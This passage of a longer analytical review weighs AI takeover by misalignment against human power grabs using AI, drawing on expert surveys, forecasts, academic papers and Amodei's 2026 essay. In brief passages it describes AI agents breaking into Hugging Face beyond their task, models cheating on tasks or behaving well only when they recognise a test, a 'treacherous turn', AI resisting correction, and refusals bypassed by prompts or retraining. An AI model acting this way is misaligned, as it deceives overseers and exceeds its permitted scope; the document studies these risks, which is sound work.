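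The organisers then asked which problems should get more or less of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Takeover by humans using AI scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing it. Work on making the future better if humanity survives scored +0.51, and takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

The respondents were judging the value of additional effort, and far more people already work on alignment than on preventing power grabs, so their answers don't show that they thought misaligned AI was the smaller danger. A score near zero suggests that, on average, they were fairly content with the share of resources misalignment already receives.

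Respondents' answers also varied with when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI able to do more than 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply than people. Those who gave even odds of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. One possible reason is that, with more time, existing alignment work is more likely to succeed and new work on power grabs could achieve something. If expectations about timing do drive priorities, the rapid progress later in 2026 may have moved some respondents back towards prioritising misalignment.

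Respondents could also name up to three kinds of work that deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% named technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. More respondents named advocacy, policy and relations between the United States and China. Such work could help with either danger. For example, a treaty that slowed AI development would give alignment researchers more time and make it harder for anyone to race ahead and seize power.

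MacAskill ran an even smaller survey at the same meeting. He asked 16 people to imagine placing one highly capable person wherever they would do the most good. Power concentration came first and misaligned AI second, while AI's effects on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with how to govern the world after AGI. He warned that the sample was tiny and that the respondents were probably not typical.

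One commenter thought the larger survey had the same problem. He argued that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared certain ideas, then pointed them to memos by prominent members of the same circle, some of which called for more work on human takeovers. He objected that the results were then reported as the view of the field's leaders, and guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups that might be missing, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers.

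The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, though they lacked the data to say how many. They added that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent. If correct, this reply addresses the concern about the memos but not the one about the guest list, and the organisers accepted that the meeting selected for certain views.

The same critic pointed out that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others may have wanted the whole field to grow. The −0.14 for misalignment could therefore reflect doubts about its importance, or just a wish to shift resources to preventing power grabs. The 0.92 gap between the two problems' scores is better evidence of the respondents' priorities than either score alone.

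### What AI researchers thought in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at six leading AI venues. These researchers build AI, and most do not specialise in its risks. One version of the survey asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

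Who is surveyed can change such results greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people at a Harvard University event on the subject nearly the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The surveys were more than two years apart and differed in other ways, but people who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are clearly a poor guide to what AI researchers think.

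The 2023 survey came close to measuring how much of the risk researchers attribute to misalignment. It asked a different random group of researchers to estimate the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. This question excludes cases in which people keep control of AI and misuse it, so the estimates should have been lower, but they were slightly higher. In this group, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those who considered every route. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the similar results suggest either that researchers thought nearly all the risk came from loss of control or that they answered both questions with the same general sense of alarm.

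There is good reason to suspect the latter, because the wording of other questions in the survey greatly affected the answers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is very hard to justify.

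Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The table shows the share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for each of the top five scenarios.

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
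| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The list included a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly, but this scenario did not rank in the top five. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether researchers ranked a scenario highly because they thought it was likely, because they thought it would be terrible, or both. Still, ordinary AI researchers were already more concerned about disruption and misuse than about misalignment in 2023. The recent shift in emphasis has therefore occurred mainly among people who work on existential risk, and it has brought their views closer to those of other AI researchers.

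In earlier rounds of the survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

These answers are now three years old. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, published answers to common questions about its methods in October 2025, but it does not appear to have published the 2024 results. The most recent large sample of AI researchers was therefore taken before AI agents did much useful work.

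### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates below are medians, except for the Delphi study's 18%, which is a mean.

| What counts | Who answered | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Forecasting panel's experts | 2050 | 62% |
| Power centralisation causes a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable harm | Delphi experts | 2030 | 18% |
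| AI kills a tenth of humanity, if progress is rapid | Forecasting panel's experts | 2100 | 10% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | None | 5% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Safety leaders | 2100 | 25% |

Much of the variation comes from different definitions of a disaster, but some of it is real disagreement. The forecasting panel's experts thought that if the event in the top row happened at all, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies an overall probability of about 16% (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 to dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Some of the difference arises because they could also count harms to rights and democracy. The rest may arise because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, specialists often give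 extreme outcomes a much higher probability than superforecasters do.

An earlier tournament found the same tendency. According to Grace and colleagues, in 2022 the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3% and the median expert on existential risk gave 4.75%. Neither superforecasters' nor specialists' estimates should be the default. Superforecasters have a better record on questions that resolve within a few years, but no one has a track record on extinction. Specialists know the arguments better, but they are also more likely to have chosen the subject because the arguments convinced them.

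These surveys are a better guide to rankings than to levels of risk, because someone who exaggerates every danger may still rank the dangers correctly. They give reasonable support for treating power concentration as a concern comparable to misalignment, but much weaker support for putting it first, a view that mostly appears when people consider where extra effort would help.

### How the arguments had changed by 2019

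The arguments for prioritising AI safety had changed before. In 2019 Tom Adamczewski traced how they had moved on from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published five years earlier. Bostrom saw misalignment as the source of danger, assumed that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

That conclusion depended on the jump, which would let one AI system gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and leave developers no chance to learn by trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. If AI improves gradually, other systems can keep pace, and developers can study weaker models that misbehave.

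Paul Christiano and Katja Grace (lead author of the surveys of AI researchers) made arguments that relied on misalignment but not on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, much like the prosaic alignment argument on Ngo's list. Adamczewski thought they had left open whether the gradual loss of human values counts as an existential risk. Others relied on neither assumption, and argued that AI might be misused, make war between great powers more likely, or intensify competition until it eroded people's values.

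Adamczewski objected that supporters of the newer arguments had generally developed them in less detail than Bostrom had developed his, and that the dangers not involving misalignment were rarely existential in scale. He also found it hard to tell which argument motivated people, which made it difficult to test whether their choice of work followed from their reasons.

Later work partly answers the first complaint. Davidson and colleagues describe how a coup with obedient AI might succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose their influence without a coup. The second complaint is harder to answer, because the claim that such losses would be permanent is still the least certain part of both arguments.

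### Hutchinson's explanation of the recent shift

In 2026, Hutchinson asked why longtermists had become more concerned about power concentration relative to AI takeover. She found that changes in the world justified a new ranking, but that social pressures could have produced one even without those changes.

The ranking has moved partly because alignment looks more promising than it did a decade ago. Back then, it seemed possible that an AI would fail to understand human goals at all. Models can now work out what someone wants from a vague request, and when their goals differ from ours, the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so each additional person probably adds less.

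The evidence from 2026 only partly supports this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a motive people could understand, but they went ahead after noting that the attack was outside their task, so understanding people's wishes was clearly not enough to prevent it. The growth of the field is a stronger reason, because an extra alignment researcher now adds less, even if the problem is as hard as before.

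Hutchinson's next reason is the speed of AI progress. If AI went from useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan how to seize power with it. If progress took many decades, governments could adapt their laws and institutions. At a speed in between, a few people would have time to see how valuable control of superintelligence would be and prepare to take it, but governments would not have time to stop them.

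This is probably her best reason, because it explains why the same evidence should lower concern about one danger and raise it about the other. The gradual progress that weakened Bostrom's argument about a sudden jump also gives would-be dictators time to plan. The reason would apply less if progress became much faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That is still not close to a jump within days, but further acceleration could shift some of the concern back to misalignment.

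She also thinks the US federal government is in a worse state for the arrival of transformative AI than people might have expected, because it is unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. This matters a great deal if AI transforms society within a few years, but elections could change the government, so its current state is a weak basis for a lasting ranking. The forecasting panel's median expert is also less worried, and expects no overall rise in authoritarian governments among the largest economies unless AI progress is rapid.

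Opinion could also have shifted for reasons that don't make the new view more accurate. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days and most of the board left. Hutchinson suggests that such events made the pursuit of power by leading figures in AI feel vivid and frightening, even to people who should have expected it. Growing political division in the United States also made the defence of democracy feel urgent.

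AI safety has also gained many allies who do not share longtermists' concern for the very distant future. More of these allies find extreme power concentration plausible than extinction, which makes power concentration a useful cause to unite around and gives longtermists an incentive to emphasise it, perhaps without noticing. The critic of the safety leaders' survey described a similar process on a smaller scale, in which prominent people promote an idea and then find that their colleagues agree with it.

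Hutchinson was inclined to rank dangers other than extinction somewhat higher than she used to. She worried that she was partly following the mood around her without fully understanding the reasons for it. She also suspected that her old ranking had a similar flaw, because it relied on a strong intuition that human actions rarely have lasting effects, and an intuition formed in an ordinary world may be a poor guide to a world with superintelligence.

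### Whether changing reasons are a warning sign

Hutchinson's worry about her own thinking resembles Ngo's warning about people who keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo added that the danger of motivated thinking is greater when nobody is clear about which assumptions the arguments share, because an objection that defeats one argument may also defeat others without anyone noticing.

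Ngo was right to treat changing reasons as only weak evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people change their reasons for fearing a danger 50% of the time if it is real, because they learn more about it, and 80% of the time if it is imaginary, because each reason fails in turn. Someone who thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should lower that to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8), or about 38%, after seeing the reasons change. That is a noticeable fall, but good direct evidence could easily outweigh it.

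His comparison with nuclear weapons shows that a worry can be sound even if one of the reasons for it turns out to be wrong. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an explosion could start a runaway chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it would not. Nuclear weapons were still extremely dangerous, because people could use them deliberately or set them off by accident.

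However, the comparison with nuclear weapons was bound to favour worrying, because everyone already knows that they turned out to be dangerous. A fair test would also include fears that came to nothing after people changed their reasons for them. Ngo conceded part of this when he noted that some arguments that would have seemed credible in the 1930s probably look silly now. The nuclear case shows that a danger can be real even when the reasons for fearing it change, but it cannot show how often this happens.

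Many people in AI safety have changed which work they recommend. People who were only defending a conclusion would probably have kept recommending the same work. The safety leaders ranked technical research tenth of 14, although it had long been one of their field's central activities, and many favoured moving effort towards a danger on which few of them had worked. Bostrom's idea of a sudden jump in AI capability also lost support for a good reason, since AI has so far improved through many smaller steps.

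Researchers have changed how they rank the dangers of AI, but they still conclude that AI deserves priority. People whose careers and friendships depend on that conclusion would find it hard to give up, and they can move from one AI danger to another without doing so. Someone in the field could test their thinking by writing down in advance what evidence would make them rank AI below, say, pandemics or nuclear war. If all plausible evidence would only move them between misalignment and power concentration, Ngo's warning applies to them.

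Concern about power concentration probably reflects more than fashion within the safety community, because groups outside that community share it. AI researchers were worried about authoritarian control in 2023, and in 2025 the Delphi experts, most of them at universities and other research organisations, put power centralisation level with misalignment. The safety leaders' memos are unlikely to explain either result. Fashion may still have influenced when the safety community took up the concern.

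## Whether work on one danger helps or hinders work on the other

The ranking of the two dangers would matter less if the same work reduced both than if work on one diverted effort from the other or made the other worse. Since 2023, critics have said that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI is already doing. More recently, some people who fear extinction have argued that alignment research adds to the danger from obedient AI.

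### The distraction charge

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists published a letter calling the prevention of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a malicious or reckless person with an AI could do any harm people feared from a rogue AI, and could do it much sooner. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, addressing the harm that existing systems were already doing should come first.

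They also argued that the industry leaders who signed the letter were best placed to gain wealth and power from AI, and that the rules these leaders wanted against rogue AI would entrench their position.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Montreal academics and a Google vice president) put more weight on scarcity. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funding goes to whatever society calls a priority. They compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger that gets little money because problems like climate change are more pressing. They objected to ranking the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they didn't want research on it to stop, and they expected some of that research, such as work on detecting manipulative AI, to be useful immediately.

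The claim that dangerous AI is a distant prospect is harder to defend after a year in which AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations. But the point about scarcity doesn't depend on how distant the danger is, because a legislature that spends time on a real threat still has less time for everything else.

Whether concern about other AI dangers takes attention away from present harms depends on whether the total attention given to AI can grow. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities. The total may be fixed, so that more attention for one problem means less for another. Or alarm about one problem may draw attention to AI as a whole, and some of that may go to other problems.

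Suppose legislators spend 100 hours a year on AI, 20 of them on takeover and 80 on present harms. Alarm about extinction then raises the time spent on takeover to 50 hours. Present harms get 50 hours if the total stays at 100, but 100 hours if the total rises to 150. They get less time than before only if the total grows by less than 30 hours.

Häggström cites two early studies which suggest that attention to AI safety also increases concern about present harms. One found that attention to AI ethics grew during 2023, after the surge of alarm about extinction, but GPT-4 was released that same spring, so the cause is hard to identify. The other was an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of dealing with present harms. Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, also found that requests for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from people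 concerned with present harms.

### Experiments on distraction

The best evidence comes from three larger experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

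The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. "Unclear" marks results that could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

| What people rated | Scale | First measurement | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
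| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

Only the −0.42 effect supports the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in the second. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read about the end of humanity.

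*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments tested only whether fear of extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harms. They did not test whether it changes which grants foundations make, whom lobbyists meet or which bills legislatures take up, which is what Richards and colleagues had written about. A survey respondent can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage.

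Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the charge against talk of extinction into four claims that it attracts investment to AI, lets executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

They find little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which would be strange if it wanted people to talk about danger. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes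 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The California example is the most useful because it concerns what a government did, though it covers only one state in one year. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data first, but someone worried about takeover might think that ineffective. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper is not neutral in the dispute.

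The charge is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion, and it remains unproven for budgets. Testing it for budgets would require following the same funders and legislatures for several years to see what they cut when they began to address extinction risk. Among people who already work on existential risk, concern about AI takeover seems to have extended to human power grabs, since most of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 wanted more work on such power grabs.

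### The price of obedience

Even with unlimited attention, success against one danger could increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. Such AI might disempower humanity if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, it will carry out the wishes of someone who might want to rule everyone else. A would-be dictator needs AI that can follow a long plan without pursuing its own aims, which is the kind of AI alignment researchers are trying to make possible.

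Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off may be avoidable, depending partly on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned with a company's owners could harm everybody else, but one that served everyone's interests would leave nobody outside to harm. Partial alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover without making the AI reliable enough to run a dictatorship. But a partially aligned AI might instead be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still be dangerous in its own right.

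They also distinguish between an AI whose goals match its owner's current goals and one whose goals change as its owner's do. The first is less useful to an owner who later decides to seize power, because it will still have the old goals. But it may resist correction if the developers made a mistake about those goals or circumstances change. Many safety researchers therefore want AI that people can always correct, but anyone who gains control of such an AI can change its goals so that it helps with a coup.

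In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several current techniques probably increase the risk of misuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including people who intend harm. Training for harmlessness counteracts this by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests.

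Refusals are fragile, however. Users keep finding prompts that get round them, and a small amount of further training can remove them. They protect least against the developer, who can retrain the model at will. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, in which a model rather than people gives the feedback, acknowledged that their method made it easier to train "pernicious systems".

Other techniques, such as robustness research and AI control, avoid most of this problem because they don't make a model much better at carrying out a tyrant's wishes. Robustness researchers try to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or deceptive inputs, which makes the model harder to hijack. AI control limits the damage a model can do even if its goals are bad.

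A simple formula shows when the trade-off would make alignment research a mistake:

total risk = (1 − p) × t + p × m

Here *p* is the chance that the first very powerful AI is obedient, *t* is the chance of catastrophe if it is misaligned, and *m* is the chance of catastrophe if it is obedient. In this example, which uses invented numbers, *t* is 50%.

| Chance that the AI is obedient | Total risk if *m* is 20% | Total risk if *m* is 10% |
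|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 26% |
| 80% | 26% | 18% |

In the middle column, alignment research that raises *p* from 60% to 80% removes 10 points of takeover risk but adds 4 points of risk from the people in charge. The research is still worth doing on these figures, as it is for anyone who thinks misaligned AI is more dangerous than obedient AI. Someone who thinks the opposite should conclude that it makes matters worse.

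The table also shows that the two kinds of work increase each other's value. Alignment research lowers the total by 6 points without any work on misuse, and by 8 if *m* has already been halved. Halving *m* likewise lowers the total by 6 points before the alignment research and by 8 after it. So the trade-off is a reason to do more about power concentration as alignment improves, but a poor reason to abandon alignment research.

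### Whether alignment research brings the danger closer

A different objection is that alignment research makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people pay too much attention to whether superintelligent AI escapes human control, and that the underlying danger is the power it provides, whoever or whatever uses it. Superintelligence might discover what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill nearly everyone, such as an engineered virus. If so, a single aligned system that refuses to share the recipe won't help for long, because armies, criminals and idealists will build or modify systems that don't refuse.

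Nielsen thinks companies will pay for alignment anyway, because customers and governments want AI that behaves well. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano developed from the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but the technique made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most quickly adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start a race towards superintelligence.

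Nielsen thinks people have mistaken alignment, which is one part of safety, for the whole. He compares this to a swimmer who tries to reach the Olympics by training only their arms, which helps at first but eventually makes them a poor swimmer. He recommends working on things the market won't pay for, such as new institutions, defences against dangerous technologies, or a slowdown. His model is fire safety, since nobody can make a match that is safe everywhere. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection, much of it on safer building construction, and fire still did $55 billion of damage.

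Some readers took Nielsen to mean that nobody should align superintelligence. He answered that alignment may well be necessary, but that an extra person will nearly always do more good elsewhere. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised a harder case, in which one AI system comes to dominate the world and its alignment decides everything. Nielsen replied that companies would still supply plenty of alignment research, and that such research had probably both brought a dominant AI closer and made one less likely to emerge at all. He admitted that the issue was very complicated.

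His history of ChatGPT is plausible, but it is one example, and it doesn't show how much later the race would have started without Christiano's technique. Another company might soon have found a different way to make chatbots polite.

The claim that the market will supply alignment is also only partly right. Companies have good reason to fix a chatbot that insults customers or ignores their instructions, because customers notice. But customers can't see whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. A company would also bear only a small part of the harm from an AI takeover, so it has too little incentive to prevent one. Amodei, who runs such a company, writes that steering models has some commercial benefits but that competition will make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of AI acting against people. Nielsen's objection therefore applies much more to research that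 makes products pleasant and reliable than to research that looks for hidden goals.

### Four policies compared

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that laws and public spending involve fewer trade-offs than technical work, and that many policies would reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. The table extends the comparison to the wider disruption that obedient AI could cause.

| Policy | Danger from misaligned AI | Danger from obedient AI | Main conflict |
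|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | Falls, because researchers have more time | Falls, because workers and institutions have more time | A country that doesn't slow down might dominate those that do |
| Outside testing | Falls if tests reveal bad goals | Falls for weapons, but hardly changes for jobs | A government that can block models gains power over their developers |
| Wide access to models | Probably rises if anyone can copy and alter them | Falls for power concentration, but rises for weapons | The best protection against a monopoly also arms attackers |
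| Income support | Hardly changes directly | Falls for poverty, but not for coups | People come to depend on whoever pays them |

Slowing development has the widest benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race would increase the risk of AI takeover, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment. A race might also start a war, because a country that expected its rival's AI to dominate it would have a reason to attack first.

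People who favour racing often think they have no choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent that view with a game between two countries. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this exaggerates what the winner would gain, since the winner might lose control of its AI or fail to dominate anyone. Suppose those risks reduce the 4 points to 2.5. A country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too. It should still race against a rival that is certain to race, because 2 points are better than none. So each country needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

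Another argument against slowing AI development is that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, so their work would slow down too. This is a reason to time a slowdown carefully, but researchers already have plenty to learn from the models of 2026.

Outside testing also helps with both dangers, though unevenly. In its 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic wanted independent examiners to test the largest models for four things: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate the other three. A government could then block the release of an unsafe model. None of the tests covers jobs or whether a model is secretly loyal to one person. Blocking release would also do little about a model that its developer used only internally, and some AI-enabled coups might begin that way.

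The same proposals are an example of one danger helping to build support for action on another. Throughout 2025 and into early 2026, Anthropic backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. It then began supporting stricter, binding rules, largely because its Claude Mythos Preview model showed how much damage AI could do to computer security. Criminals could do that damage without a misaligned AI, but the proposed rules would also cover loss of control.

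Work on the two dangers conflicts most over access to models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model, study it or retrain it. This helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few companies to control AI. But nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Nielsen cites an experiment in which it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic pathogens. Richards and colleagues, by contrast, complain that limits on open release could hinder transparency and rules against monopolies.

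Providing access to models through the developer's own servers is a partial compromise. Many people can use the models and the developer can monitor for misuse, but it can also cut off anyone it chooses. Guaranteed access for courts, legislatures and independent auditors would reduce that power without giving everyone the weights.

Amodei gives another reason not to rely on many AI systems keeping one another in check. Companies use similar training methods, and the high cost of training may mean that most systems descend from a few models. If the methods fail, they could fail in all the systems at once.

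Income support has the least to do with takeover. If AI makes the economy much richer, there should be enough money for both income support and alignment research. Anthropic suggested insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs and, if the demand for labour fell permanently, long-term payments funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. Such payments could help with misalignment indirectly, since Amodei fears that mass unemployment would force governments to deal with every other danger amid public anger and perhaps unrest.

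### Amodei's agenda and his position

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is one of the most prominent attempts to act on both reasons for AI safety at once. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared in a data centre. The country might have hostile aims. If it followed orders, terrorists or a dictator could use it. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might put millions of people out of work or change the world faster than anyone could cope with.

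In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) found Amodei's remedies more notable than his warnings. To prevent misalignment, Amodei wants better training, tools for looking inside models, public reports of failures and transparency laws. To prevent dictatorship, he wants to keep advanced chips from China, give democracies powerful AI for their defence, and forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. For the economy, he wants better data on job losses and, eventually, progressive taxation.

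He recognises that these aims conflict. Building AI carefully takes time, and democracies that take too long might fall behind dictatorships. Weapons that protect a democracy could later help its leaders seize power. A government that overreacts to the threat of bioterrorism could end up putting everyone under surveillance.

In January, Amodei proposed slowing AI development in dictatorships but not in democracies. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI everywhere "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or countries would continue if some stopped. If China could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, democracies would gain a few years' lead and could use part of that time to work on safety. This would reduce the danger of takeover only if they used the time that way. Competing companies may use it to build faster, so Amodei also wants common rules for them.

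Amodei's position as head of Anthropic is a reason to examine his plan closely. A slowdown would cost his company revenue, while chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Lazar and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI leaders would propose rules that strengthened their own position, and Anthropic helped write the transparency laws it supported. But the California and New York laws exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so they apply to Anthropic and its large rivals rather than to small challengers. Amodei also suggests a tax aimed at AI companies and lists them among the groups that might use AI to seize power.

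Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count Amodei among those who encourage racing, and they would rather seek an agreement between the rivals. Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce one, but his own argument for chip controls gives some reason to think it could be done. He calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. If they are scarce enough for export controls to hold a country back for years, inspectors might also be able to count the chips and check whether each side was slowing down as promised.
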